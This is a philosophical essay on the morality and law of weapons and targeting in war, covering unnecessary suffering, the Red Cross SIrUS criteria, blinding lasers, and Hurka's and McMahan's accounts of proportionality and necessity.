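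Of Lazar's reasons why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, only the objection to using people clearly separates the two bombers. The people who live around the arms factory are as likely to be innocent as the people on the housing estate, and just as defenceless, so those facts count equally against both bombers.

Someone who accepts this argument could either permit more deliberate killing of civilians or permit fewer civilian deaths as side effects. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer defended a stricter version of double effect. He argued that soldiers must try to prevent civilian deaths as well as not intend them, and must accept some additional risk to themselves to do so. The tactical bomber might have to fly lower, through heavier anti-aircraft fire, if that would halve the number of people killed around the factory.

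## Weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering

Walzer's tactical bomber has to accept extra danger to spare civilians, but nobody owes enemy soldiers that much. The law allows a sniper to shoot a sentry dead without warning. But it forbids the sniper to use a poisoned bullet, a bullet that explodes inside the body, or a laser that would leave the sentry alive but blind. It is puzzling that the sniper may kill the sentry but may not blind him, since blinding does him less harm.

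### From explosive bullets to Protocol I

The classic answer comes from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of mostly European states gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The ban is now out of date, but lawyers still rely on the preamble, which Meyrowitz reproduces in *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*. The preamble starts from the principle on which Dill and Shue built their rule, that war's only legitimate object is to weaken the enemy's military forces. Disabling as many men as possible is enough for that. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go further than this object requires, so using them is contrary to the laws of humanity.

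On this reasoning, soldiers may shoot an enemy soldier only to stop him from fighting. The shot may kill him, but that is not its purpose, and once he is out of the fight, nobody has a reason to hurt him more.

In *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium*, the legal scholar Christopher Greenwood explains how the delegates applied this to the weapons of their day. An ordinary rifle bullet could already disable a man, and an explosive bullet only gave him a worse wound and made him more likely to die. An artillery shell was just as deadly, but the delegates did not ban it because one shell could disable several men or destroy equipment. They rejected the argument that explosive bullets were justified because a wounded man might recover and fight again. By implication, they also rejected the argument that a savage weapon is useful because it frightens the enemy, which would make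 almost any cruelty count as useful.

The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 turned the idea into a binding rule against weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". In 1977, Article 35(2) of the first Additional Protocol made it a basic rule of warfare and extended it to methods as well as weapons. It also replaced "calculated to" with "of a nature to", which removed any suggestion that the designer's intentions matter. Meyrowitz complains that the older English translations lost part of the meaning of the French phrase *maux superflus*, which covers superfluous deaths as well as suffering. A weapon that painlessly killed everyone it hit could therefore also break the rule.

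### Weighing suffering or excluding it

Lawyers disagree about what makes suffering unnecessary. Some weigh the suffering against the weapon's military usefulness, so that a useful enough weapon is lawful however much suffering it causes. Others hold that causing certain injuries is always unlawful.

Greenwood defends weighing a weapon's military effect against the suffering it causes. He cites a Japanese court which reasoned that international law need not prohibit a weapon with great military effect, however inhuman its results. The case concerned the atomic bombings, which the court nevertheless found unlawful.

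Weighing suffering against military gain can mean two things. Suppose ten soldiers hold a bunker. High explosive would put eight of them out of action, while a flame weapon would put out all ten and leave them with terrible burns. On the first reading, suffering is unnecessary only when another weapon would be equally effective and cause less of it, so the flame weapon is lawful. On the second, the suffering must also be in proportion to the gain, and burning ten men to stop two more may be too much.

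Greenwood speaks of balancing advantage against suffering, which suggests the stricter test. But he also says that this rule is weaker than the one protecting civilians, which can oblige an army to give up an advantage it cannot get any other way. He includes cost, supply and the attackers' safety among the military considerations to be weighed against suffering. If the two remaining defenders would shoot three of the attackers, the attackers' commander does not have to accept those losses to spare the defenders from burns.

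Because so much counts in a weapon's favour, few weapons fail the test. Greenwood himself finds it hard to name one weapon introduced in the twentieth century that lawyers broadly agree breaks the general rule against unnecessary suffering. A 1973 United Nations survey still gave barbed lances and glass-filled projectiles as its examples.

Meyrowitz opposes weighing a weapon's military advantage against the suffering it causes. He thinks that once lawmakers have decided that a weapon causes superfluous injury, armies must not use it, even on an occasion when it would cause none. He argues that "useless" suffering can be militarily useful, since a banned weapon might decide a war. In his view, the laws of war differ from the military principle of not wasting effort because an army that obeys them may have to forgo an advantage that no lawful weapon could give it.

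Greenwood and Meyrowitz disagree less than they seem to, since Greenwood accepts that treaties on particular weapons can forbid uses that the general rule would allow. They disagree mainly about weapons that no treaty names. Meyrowitz's argument is less useful for these because it depends on lawmakers having already decided.

Krasny (2022), in *Examining the Interpretation of the Principle Prohibiting Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, describes weighing as the traditional and still predominant approach, but argues that the emphasis has shifted towards long-term effects on health since the Vietnam War. He also argues that because the law of war stops applying when a war ends, a weapon that harms people indefinitely exceeds what that law can permit. This argument seems too broad, because an ordinary bullet through the spine also harms someone for life. It is more persuasive for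 injuries that keep developing, such as those caused by radiation, and Krasny's main example is nuclear weapons.

Act-consequentialists weigh a weapon's harms against its military advantage, but unlike generals, they count an enemy's burns as fully as a compatriot's. They also count the burden on his family and the risk that other armies will copy the weapon. They would not approve a flame weapon just because it is the only way to gain a small advantage.

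Rule-consequentialists can support outright bans for the reason Brandt gave for protecting prisoners, which is that armies lose little by accepting such rules. They can also argue that the people who would have to weigh a weapon's usefulness against the suffering it causes are poorly placed to do so. When a weapon is new, often only its developers know how well it works and what it does to people, and they are hardly impartial. Infantrymen cannot make the judgment either, because someone else has chosen their weapons, usually years before the battle. Greenwood repeats the lawyer Frits Kalshoven's remark that soldiers do not carry a range of weapons like a bag of golf clubs.

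Deontologists have the most obvious reason to rule out some injuries outright, though threshold deontologists would allow exceptions when enough is at stake. All deontologists must explain which injuries are ruled out and why fatal gunshot wounds are not among them.

### Attacking the man and not the soldier

Nagel begins his explanation with army doctors. Shooting the enemy's medical officers and letting the wounded die might be efficient, since many of the wounded would otherwise return to the front. Nagel thinks this is wrong because medical care meets needs that a soldier has as a human being, and his enemies' quarrel is not with his existence as a human being.

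Nagel applies the same idea to poison, disease and weapons designed to maim or disfigure, which he says "attack the men, not the soldiers". The dum-dum bullet, banned in 1899, has an exposed lead tip that spreads open inside the body. Nagel argues that its effects extend far beyond what the combat situation requires. The same is true of napalm. Its burns continue to cause a soldier pain and disfigurement in hospital and at home, after he has stopped being an enemy.

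Whether a dum-dum bullet does more damage than it needs to is partly a factual question. At the Hague conference of 1899, a British delegate defended it by arguing that smaller modern bullets could pass through charging men without stopping them, and he described who those men would be in openly racist terms. Many police forces use expanding bullets today, partly because they are less likely to go through a suspect and hit a bystander. If the bullet sometimes stops a man an ordinary bullet would not, some of its extra damage is directed at him as a soldier. To identify the damage that is not, Nagel would have to compare weapons much as Greenwood does. They would still disagree about the bunker, where Nagel would forbid the flame weapon even if nothing else could reach the last two men.

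Nagel also relies on a sense of horror that may not be trustworthy. Greenwood observes that many societies have treated fire as uniquely terrible without seriously comparing its effects with those of other weapons. Self-interest can also be mistaken for humanitarian concern. People tried to ban the crossbow in the twelfth century partly because of the wounds it caused, but also because it let common infantrymen kill knights.

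Ordinary bullets are a harder problem for Nagel's test, since death ends a man's whole life and not just his military career. Nagel admitted in a footnote that he was unsure why people may try to kill those who are trying to kill them, rather than only try to stop them with force that may turn out to be fatal.

If armies are permitted only to stop enemy soldiers, they should not shoot when less force would do. A patrol that finds an enemy asleep beside his rifle, for example, could take the rifle and tie him up. But the law is usually understood to allow the patrol to shoot him, and the Red Cross caused controversy when it suggested that soldiers should use no more force than the situation requires.

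In most fighting, the least force that reliably stops someone is often lethal. A rifleman who aims at a leg will probably miss, and a man with a leg wound can still throw a grenade. This defence of bullets would fail if armies acquired a harmless weapon that worked as well.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on rioters. In *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons*, Allhoff asks why soldiers may kill their enemies but may not use a gas that makes them cough. He gives the example of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that both superpowers turned into a weapon during the Cold War. It causes high fever and exhaustion but kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects. The treaty on biological weapons forbids soldiers to use it, though they may still bomb their enemies.

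The best arguments for banning incapacitating gases concern the results of using them. Armies could use even a harmless gas to make men easier to shoot, as they used poison gas in the First World War. The dose is also very hard to control. In 2002 Russian special forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where Chechen fighters were holding almost a thousand hostages, and it killed 129 of the hostages. Nagel's distinction between the man and the soldier does not explain the ban, and he himself suggested that the ban might have to rest on the danger of escalation and the usefulness of keeping a limit that nations already respect.

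### Mercy for an enemy one may kill

Larry May argues in *War Crimes and Just War* that soldiers owe their enemies humane treatment, meaning mercy and compassion, whatever those enemies have done and even while soldiers are allowed to kill them. He takes from the Roman philosopher Seneca the idea that mercy means imposing less than someone deserves. So it would be wrong to burn a soldier even if he deserved it.

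May gives two reasons for this. Soldiers who take a prisoner make that person completely dependent on them, and so acquire duties of care. Soldiers also need a sense of honour, because people whose job is killing must hold themselves to higher standards of restraint than usual if they are to be more than killers.

*Shooting Poisoned Arrows* (May, 2007) uses the ancient ban on poison as a test case. It notes that people condemned poison as inhumane or dishonourable even when it seemed necessary for a military objective. Weighing suffering against usefulness cannot easily explain this condemnation.

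The review essay *The Rules of War* (2007) treats May's theory as a form of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. It objects that "humaneness" is a vague guide in battle, whereas any soldier can understand a rule against chemical weapons. That clarity is a good reason to put the rule in military manuals, but May could agree and still say that humaneness is what justifies it.

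According to a review, *War Crimes and Just War* argues that armies may usually not use weapons against which the enemy has no defence, such as poisons. I doubt that this is the right test. A sentry has no defence against a sniper either, and a weapon that nobody can take cover from is effective for that reason. The test would also make gas worse to use against a poor army than against one with good masks.

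May accepts some of these consequences. The review describes a soldier aiming at an enemy who is naked, unarmed and bathing hundreds of yards behind the lines. The law and many just war theorists permit the shot, but May does not. His position restricts bullets as well as poison, and it brings him closer to pacifism without making him a pacifist.

May's point about dependence looks more promising, if it can be extended from prisoners to the wounded. A man who has collapsed from poison is as helpless as a prisoner, and his attacker made him so. A rifleman can stop firing when the enemy drops his weapon, but nobody can withdraw a poison or an infection. Napalm also keeps burning someone who has stopped fighting. This would explain why such weapons seem worse than guns, although it would give no reason to condemn the dum-dum bullet, which does all its damage at once.

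### A surgeon's definition

Philosophers and lawyers had argued about unnecessary suffering for more than a century with very little numerical data. In the 1990s Robin Coupland, a surgeon at the International Committee of the Red Cross, led a group of experts who tried to define it medically. Their SIrUS Project, named after the initials of "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", drew on military publications and a Red Cross database of 26,636 people its hospitals had treated for war wounds.

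The group measured what ordinary bullets, shells and bombs do, and proposed to treat worse effects as unnecessary suffering. Coupland, in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, gives four criteria. A weapon meets the definition if its design can be expected to cause any one of these:

1. a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
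2. death in more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% in hospital;
3. grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification;
4. effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Ordinary weapons stayed within these limits. Among 8,295 patients, 9.9% of those hit by bullets and 8.3% of those hit by fragments had grade 3 wounds. Of the patients who reached a Red Cross hospital within a day, 4.6% of those with bullet wounds and 4.0% of those with fragment wounds died. Of 102 burn patients, 19 (18.6%) died. The burn group is small, and the figures do not separate napalm burns from other burns, but they support Nagel's belief that burns are an exceptionally bad kind of wound.

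The criteria condemn weapons for their effects, regardless of their design. Coupland points out that the 1899 ban covers bullets built in a certain way, so a manufacturer can make a lawful bullet cause equally large wounds by increasing its speed. Poison gas fails the first criterion because it causes a specific abnormal state, even though the death rate among American gas casualties in the First World War was well within the limits on mortality.

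In 1998 the World Medical Association called on its members to endorse the proposal, and thirteen national associations had done so by the following April. Military lawyers were less convinced. Greenwood thought that the data could make weighing suffering against military advantage less anecdotal, but insisted that a weapon could not be ruled unlawful for meeting a criterion unless its military advantages had also been considered.

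Coupland had already made one concession of this kind. Weapons that destroy tanks and ships kill a large share of the crews, so they seem to exceed the limits on mortality, but he exempted them from that criterion because armies need them. If military need can excuse a high death rate among tank crews, it is hard to see why it should never excuse one among infantry.

Another problem with the baseline is that the group treated the effects of bullets and shells as normal because they were common, which does not show that they were necessary. If armies had kept using gas throughout the century, the baseline would have included its injuries. The criteria also measure injury better than pain. Allhoff describes an American device that heats the skin to 130 degrees Fahrenheit, enough to cause severe pain without damaging tissue. *The Deaths of Combatants* finds that the Red Cross guidelines are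 often hard to apply to new technologies like this, which leave no obvious wound.

In 1999 the Red Cross changed its proposal to ask states to check whether a weapon's design would cause any of the listed effects. If it would, states were to weigh those effects against the weapon's military usefulness and consider whether other lawful means could achieve the same purpose. Governments still objected, and the Red Cross stopped promoting the criteria in 2001 after a meeting of government experts. Its later guide to reviewing new weapons treats death rates and the chances of treatment as evidence to consider but sets no fixed limits.

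### Blinding lasers

In 1990 the Red Cross learned that weapons designers were developing lasers to destroy soldiers' eyesight. Even the best eye hospitals could not treat the damage. *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (Carnahan, 1996) quotes the view that blinding as a method of warfare was already unlawful because it caused superfluous injury. States did not rely on that view and in 1995 adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol does not cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily or range-finders that blind someone by accident.

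Supporters of blinding lasers said that it is better to blind an enemy than to kill him. Most people would probably agree about a single victim, but Coupland replies that ordinary weapons do not kill everyone they hit. At the highest field mortality that the Red Cross found for ordinary weapons (22%) and the hospital mortality for bullet wounds, about 26 of every 100 soldiers hit by rifles would die and 74 would survive. A laser that hit the same 100 soldiers would blind all of them without killing any.

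Let a death count as 1, an average survivable wound as 0.1, and blindness as *b*. The rifles' 26 deaths and 74 wounds then add up to 26 + 7.4 = 33.4 units of harm, and the laser's 100 blindings add up to 100*b*. The laser is worse if blindness is more than about a third as bad as death. If lasers were easier to aim and hit 200 soldiers instead of 100, they would be worse if *b* were above about 0.17. Armies would also still carry rifles, and blinded soldiers would be easier to shoot.

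Allhoff would set *b* much lower. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that people who go blind or lose a limb soon report being about as happy as they were before. If *b* were 0.1, even 200 blinded soldiers would amount to less harm than 100 soldiers shot. But a blinded soldier may become cheerful again and still need help for fifty years, or have to give up the work he was trained for. The same reasoning would also excuse a weapon designed to take off a foot, which suggests that reported happiness doesn't measure all of the harm.

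Deontologists can object to the blinding laser without settling the value of *b*. A dazzling laser could put a soldier out of the fight by taking away his sight for an hour. Blinding him permanently does no more to stop him, and it still harms him after the war. May could add that the attacker makes him dependent on other people for life. A bullet may do worse, but nobody designs bullets to make death certain, and the St Petersburg preamble condemns weapons that do. The 1995 protocol takes a similar approach to weapons that make blindness certain.

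This argument is weakest when the alternative to blinding soldiers is killing them. Suppose a commander could either blind twenty soldiers in a trench with a laser or drop a bomb that would certainly kill them all, and had no laser that would only dazzle them temporarily. By Nagel's test of what one could say to the victims, "I blinded you because otherwise I would have had to kill you" is a good justification, and most of the twenty would probably accept it. The protocol forbids the blinding laser even then. Its defenders need a reason based on results, such as the danger that commanders would find blinding easier to order than killing, and would use the laser on many soldiers whom they would otherwise have captured or left alone.

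## How proportionality weighs civilian deaths against military gains

A commander who obeys every ban on particular weapons can still kill many civilians, because ordinary bombs aimed at military targets also hit people nearby. Proportionality limits those deaths by forbidding attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military gain. But the word "excessive" is little help in judging most attacks, which fall somewhere between the two easy cases in the siege example, the vital ammunition store and the crates of old cartridges.

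In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Hurka divides the proportionality test into three questions: which goods count in favour of a war or an attack, which harms count against it, and how to weigh them against each other.

### Goods that cannot justify killing

Hurka imagines a country that has a just cause for war and a recession that the war would end, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. The recovery would be a real benefit, but he thinks it could not make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate, because merely economic goods cannot justify killing. He takes the same view of faster scientific progress and of the pleasure of soldiers who are tired of training and want to see combat.

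In his view, the goods that count are those contained in the war's just causes, which he divides into two kinds, following Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim. A sufficient just cause, such as resisting an invasion or stopping a genocide, can justify going to war on its own. A contributing just cause cannot, but a country that has a sufficient cause may pursue contributing ones too, and what it achieves by doing so counts towards proportionality. The main examples are disarming an aggressor and deterring others. On this view, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because the danger that Iraq might one day use its weapons aggressively was not a sufficient cause. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, disarming it became a legitimate aim. Similarly, criminal courts may not imprison people just for being likely to commit crimes, but when they sentence someone for a crime they may try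 to prevent further crimes.

Contributing causes can make a large difference to whether a war is proportionate. The Falkland Islands, which Argentina seized in 1982, were remote and had very few inhabitants, so defending the islands may not have been worth a war. In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka suggests that deterring other aggressors may have done more to make Britain's response proportionate. He adds that a sufficient cause must be serious. Otherwise a government could go to war over one wrongly imprisoned citizen and justify the deaths by the disarmament and deterrence the war achieved.

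Whether a good counts in a war's favour also depends on how it comes about. The Gulf War of 1991 seemed for a while to have helped Israelis and Palestinians towards peace, because the coalition against Iraq had brought Western and Arab governments together. Hurka would not count that peace in the war's favour, because it would have come from the way the coalition fought the war and not from freeing Kuwait. If the Iraq War of 2003 had led to a settlement by ending Iraq's payments to the families of suicide bombers, he would have counted it, because ending support for terrorism is a legitimate aim.

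For a single attack, the relevant goods in Hurka's account are its contribution to the war's just causes and any soldiers' lives and money it saves. He includes the savings because an army cannot be required to spend billions to spare a few enemy civilians.

Consequentialists will find these exclusions arbitrary, since a recession also ruins lives. Hurka admits that he can find no feature that unites the contributing causes on the list. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, gives a reason not to exclude economic goods completely. If an army's operations cost some enemy civilians money and happen to enrich others, the financial gains can offset the financial losses, but only those. Rule-consequentialists could accept Hurka's exclusion for their own reasons, because governments allowed to count an economic boom in favour of a war would talk themselves into war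 too easily.

### Harms that the enemy helps to cause

Hurka counts almost all of a war's harms when judging whether it is proportionate. These include the misery of soldiers who would rather not fight and damage to the economy, even though an economic boom would not count in the war's favor. He is much less certain about harms that happen partly because someone else does wrong.

The coalition's bombing in the Gulf War killed about 2,000 Iraqi civilians at first. Many more died later, largely because the bombs had damaged the plants that made water safe to drink. The Iraqi government could have prevented some of the later deaths by repairing the damage faster.

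Suppose a raid on a power station kills 40 people at once and cuts off a city's clean water, so that another 400 die. Prompt repairs would save 300 of those 400, but the attackers know the enemy government will not make them. Someone who ignores the government's part counts 440 deaths against the raid. Someone who holds the government alone responsible for the 300 counts 140. Someone who thinks the government's failure halves the attackers' responsibility for those 300 counts 290.

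Hurka rejects the extreme view that an enemy's wrongdoing always removes the attackers' responsibility. An aggressor does wrong by resisting at all, so on this view a country with a just cause could blame the aggressor for every death in the war. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for fighting. The extreme view would have allowed NATO to go to war knowing that a nuclear exchange would follow, because the Soviet leaders would have been responsible for it.

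One compromise reduces the attackers' responsibility in only two situations. In the first, the people who die made the wrong choice themselves, as suicide bombers do. In the second, the enemy's choice affects how much harm the attack does but does not start a new process of destruction. The compromise would discount the 300 deaths from dirty water but not the deaths from a Soviet nuclear strike.

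Hurka finds no decisive argument for any of these positions and leaves the question open, including for civilians the enemy uses as shields. A point in *Proportionality and Necessity* favours counting all 440. A death can be wholly the government's fault and also wholly the attackers', because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. If so, blaming the government for the broken water supply does not by itself reduce the attackers' reason to avoid those deaths.

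### Counting everything equally

James Turner Johnson, a scholar of the just war tradition, holds that a war must do more total good than evil. Hurka calls this kind of view quasi-consequentialist. It counts every good and every evil and weighs them equally, but Johnson also requires a just cause and does not ask whether something other than war would have done more good. An act-consequentialist would condemn the Gulf War if the money spent on it would have done more good as aid to Africa. Hurka considers such aid irrelevant because it would not have got Iraq out of Kuwait.

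The philosopher Douglas Lackey also counts everything, but he allows a war for a just cause unless it does a great deal more harm than good. McMahan is much stricter about civilians. He thinks killing them as a side effect needs a lesser-evil justification, so the attack must prevent substantially more harm to innocent people than it causes. He would call an attack that kills 100 civilians and saves 101 disproportionate, even though it does slightly more good than harm.

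### The legal formula

The law counts fewer goods than Hurka does. Article 51(5)(b) of the first Additional Protocol prohibits attacks that can be expected to kill or injure civilians or damage their property if the combined harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The text reproduced by Crimes of War classes such attacks as indiscriminate, so a pilot who hits the right building can still be guilty of attacking indiscriminately. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) finds that the same test is customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states.

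According to a 2018 paper from Chatham House, a London policy institute, political and economic gains do not count as military advantages, and neither does weakening the morale of the enemy's civilians. Attackers must leave out speculative gains and give less weight to advantages that are less likely.

When judging proportionality, commanders may look beyond a single strike. In 1944 the Allies attacked the Pas de Calais to draw German attention away from Normandy, where they planned to land. Those raids were valuable because they helped the landings, so under today's law the Allies would assess the military gain from the whole operation, and would have to count all the civilian deaths it caused.

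Breaking the proportionality rule is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court only if the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage.

The moral test differs from the legal one mainly in how it values the gains. Capturing a hill is a military advantage for whichever army captures it. Hurka argues that such an advantage can justify killing civilians only because of what it leads to, so an army may cause more destruction to defeat Nazi Germany than to recover the Falklands. This makes it doubtful that soldiers with an unjust cause can ever meet the moral test, whereas the law applies the same formula to both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests defending this neutrality on the grounds that any fuller account would depend on disputed moral judgements, and that people with very different moral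 theories may be able to accept a formula that avoids them.

### What the attackers could have known

Suppose the commander shells the ammunition store expecting 30 deaths, but 90 people die because a wedding party has just moved into the cellar next door. The attack may have been proportionate given its likely effects but not given its actual effects. Hurka allows both a subjective version of the test, based on the evidence available at the time, and an objective version, based on what really happens.

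The law judges proportionality by the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, without the benefit of hindsight, as the Red Cross lawyer Laurent Gisel stresses in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting of experts. This protects a commander who could not have known that civilians were present. But attackers must also do everything feasible to check their targets, so a commander who never tried to find out who was there is not protected.

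Both versions of the test require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In 2001, the right figure to compare with Afghan civilian deaths was the number of people terrorists would have killed later if the United States had not fought, and nobody could know that number for certain. Many people instead hoped that Afghan civilian deaths would stay below the 3,000 killed on September 11. Hurka points out that this was the wrong comparison, because no war could save people who were already dead.

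### Whose lives count for more?

Hurka compares soldiers and civilians on the two sides in four pairings, and finds the first two easy. He thinks that once a war has begun, an army may kill almost any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own. In the film *Saving Private Ryan*, American troops rescue a comrade from behind German lines, and nobody suggests they should limit how many Germans they kill. A government owes its civilians at least as much protection as it owes its soldiers, so it may also kill almost any number of enemy soldiers to save one civilian. Both conclusions are most plausible if the enemy soldiers are volunteers.

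Enemy civilians did not volunteer for anything, so their lives are harder to weigh against those of one's own civilians. An impartial count gives both equal weight. But most people think a father may save his daughter rather than several strangers, and Hurka believes a government may likewise favour its own citizens, though less strongly. He concludes that a country defending itself against terrorists may kill, as a side effect, somewhat more enemy civilians than it saves of its own.

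Critics object that partiality can justify helping one person before another, but not killing. A father may pull his daughter out of a river before he helps strangers, but he may not kill five strangers to save her.

Hurka replies that this objection rules out too much. The father may not kill one stranger to save five daughters either, for instance by giving them her organs. If armies had to follow the same rule, they could not kill even a few enemy civilians while saving a great many of their own. He argues that the relevant distinction in war is between targeting people and harming them as a side effect, so a fair comparison must involve a side effect.

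Hurka therefore imagines an attacker who is about to kill someone and can be stopped only with a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Arguably, a stranger should not throw it, but Hurka thinks the victim's father may, even if it will kill more than one bystander. The father's partiality is still limited. There is some number of strangers he may leave to drown while he rescues his daughter, but may not kill with the grenade.

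Judith Thomson denies that people may kill a bystander even to save their own lives. McMahan agrees, and he doubts that shared citizenship changes much. He finds it implausible that soldiers would need to save fewer fellow citizens than foreigners to justify killing one bystander. This is a good reply to Hurka. The grenade case suggests that partiality can sometimes matter even when someone is killing, but it is persuasive largely because of the bond between a father and his daughter, and most fellow citizens have never met.

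McMahan also works out how much the answer depends on such assumptions. Suppose people may kill up to two bystanders in saving themselves and can pass this permission on to the soldiers who defend them. If shared citizenship extends this permission slightly, the soldiers may kill three enemy civilians for each of their own civilians they save.

If none of this is true, McMahan turns to the trolley problem, in which most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Many of them would set off a new explosion, as an air force does, only if it saved more than five. So an army might have to save at least six civilians for each one it kills, and he finds this stricter answer more plausible. Under the permissive assumptions, saving one life can justify 18 times as many deaths as under the strict ones.

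### How much danger soldiers must accept

Hurka's last comparison is between an army's own soldiers and enemy civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO aircraft flew above 15,000 feet, where anti-aircraft fire could not reach them but their bombing was less accurate. NATO lost nobody to enemy fire, but it killed more civilians than it would have by taking greater risks, including some of the ethnic Albanians it was there to protect.

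Hurka thinks that a country may favour its soldiers because they are its citizens, but may also expect more of them because they are soldiers. He judges that these considerations roughly cancel out, so an army may kill about one enemy civilian for each of its own soldiers it saves. *Proportionality and Necessity* sets a slightly stricter standard. Because the army would be killing the civilians but only failing to save the soldiers, it must save somewhat more soldiers than it kills civilians. Hurka doubts that NATO's policy of flying high was proportionate by either standard, because he finds it hard to believe that flying lower now and then, especially to identify targets by eye, would have led to more NATO deaths than the civilian deaths it prevented.

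Governments sometimes say that the public would not accept more losses among its soldiers. Hurka allows that this may justify the leaders' choice if heavier losses really would force them to give up a just war. But it does not justify the choice of the country as a whole, because the public's excessive preference for its own soldiers is part of what is wrong.

Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer also demanded a lot of soldiers in a 2009 article prompted by Israel's war in Gaza. They imagined soldiers under fire from the roof of a building, and argued that the soldiers should try to get close enough to find out who is inside, or to aim directly at the men on the roof, rather than pull back and call for artillery that may destroy the whole building. Their reasons were that soldiers, unlike civilians, have been trained to injure others, and that a sharp line between soldiers and civilians limits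 the damage war does.

McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, agrees that soldiers must take such risks but gives different reasons. Reducing violence cannot be the overriding aim of a just war, because surrender would often reduce it more. And soldiers would have the same duty even if their army had sent them to the front untrained. He thinks soldiers have this duty because taking risks for other people is their job, as it is for firefighters. Also, a soldier who calls for artillery may kill the people in the building, whereas one who moves closer only allows the enemy to kill him. Most people think killing is harder to justify than letting someone die.

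He compares soldiers to a police officer who sees a gang beating someone and can stop it in two ways. One is safe for the officer but injures the victim, though less badly than the gang would. The other leaves the victim unharmed but gives the officer a smaller injury. The officer should accept the injury, while a passer-by with no duty to intervene may choose the safe way.

Unlike Margalit and Walzer, McMahan thinks civilians may have to share the danger if they stand to benefit. Suppose a government has imprisoned 100 civilians and will shoot 50 of them, chosen at random. Foreign troops can prevent this with an attack that will kill five of the 100. The attack raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so all of them have reason to want it. It is fairer to put the risk on them than on people in a neutral country. For the same reason, NATO could expect the Albanians in Kosovo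 to share some of the danger of their own defence, but it was wrong to move nearly all the danger away from its own forces.

Soldiers also have to be careful about which lives they count as benefits of an attack. McMahan imagines troops who can save 100 of their fellow citizens with an attack that kills 20 enemy civilians, and he stipulates that saving the 100 could justify killing at most 20. If the troops go in, ten of them will die unless they defend themselves in a way that kills two more civilians. Those ten soldiers are in danger only because of the rescue, so saving them doesn't count as a further benefit that could justify the two extra deaths. The attack would therefore exceed the limit, even though saving 110 people and killing 22 is still a ratio of five to one. The troops should go in only if they are willing to lose ten of their own. If they had expected no danger and walked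 into an ambush, McMahan would let them save the ten even though doing so kills two civilians, because proportionality depends only on the choice that people now face.

### Two bombs and a ground raid

Rockets in a depot will kill 50 of a country's people tonight unless its air force destroys the rockets first. A large bomb has a 90% chance of success and will kill 20 enemy civilians who live nearby. A smaller bomb has an 80% chance and will kill six. On average, the large bomb saves 0.9 × 50 = 45 people and the small one saves 0.8 × 50 = 40.

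The large bomb may look proportionate compared with doing nothing, since it saves more than twice as many people as it kills. Necessity requires comparing it with the small bomb. The large bomb saves five more people on average but kills 14 more. Even someone who weighs all lives equally should choose the small bomb, which saves 34 more people than it kills, compared with 25 for the large one.

A common definition of necessity would miss this, because it counts an attack as unnecessary only if a less harmful one is at least as likely to succeed, and no alternative here has a 90% chance. McMahan rejects that definition with a similar case. Soldiers can either save 100 civilians for certain but kill two bystanders, or have a 99% chance of saving them by killing ten of the enemy soldiers responsible for the threat and no bystanders. The extra percentage point does not justify killing two innocent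 people.

A better chance of success sometimes justifies more harm. If one method is certain to save 100 people but kills a bystander, and another kills nobody but works only 80% of the time, the certain method saves 20 more people on average. McMahan does not think the bystander's death is unnecessary.

The verdict on the two bombs therefore depends on the figures and on how much partiality is justified. With equal weights, the large bomb would be better if the small one's chance of success were below 62%. The large bomb kills 2.8 more civilians than the small one for each additional person it saves, which is just within McMahan's most permissive ratio. At his strictest ratio, the large bomb would have to save 120 people to be proportionate, so it is disproportionate whatever the alternatives are. The small bomb meets the strictest ratio because it would have to save 36 people and it saves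 40.

Hurka describes necessity as a comparative form of proportionality. The commander subtracts each option's relevant harms from its relevant goods and picks the option with the best balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating inaction as one of the options, which would make proportionality part of necessity.

A commander can still choose wrongly by overlooking an option. Suppose a ground raid would also have a 90% chance of destroying the rockets, but would kill two civilians and four of the attacking soldiers. The raid would kill six people, the same number as the small bomb, and save five more on average. If a soldier's death counts the same as a civilian's, as in Hurka's weighting, the raid is the best choice, and a commander who doesn't consider it will wrongly conclude that the small bomb is necessary.

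### Goods with no common measure

The bombs and the raid were easy to compare because every figure was a number of lives, but wars are also fought over other things. Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that some invaders want only to replace a country's government and will kill nobody who does not resist. Such an invader threatens people's political rights, which Norman and Rodin think are not important enough to kill for, just as you may not kill someone to stop him from keeping you away from the polls.

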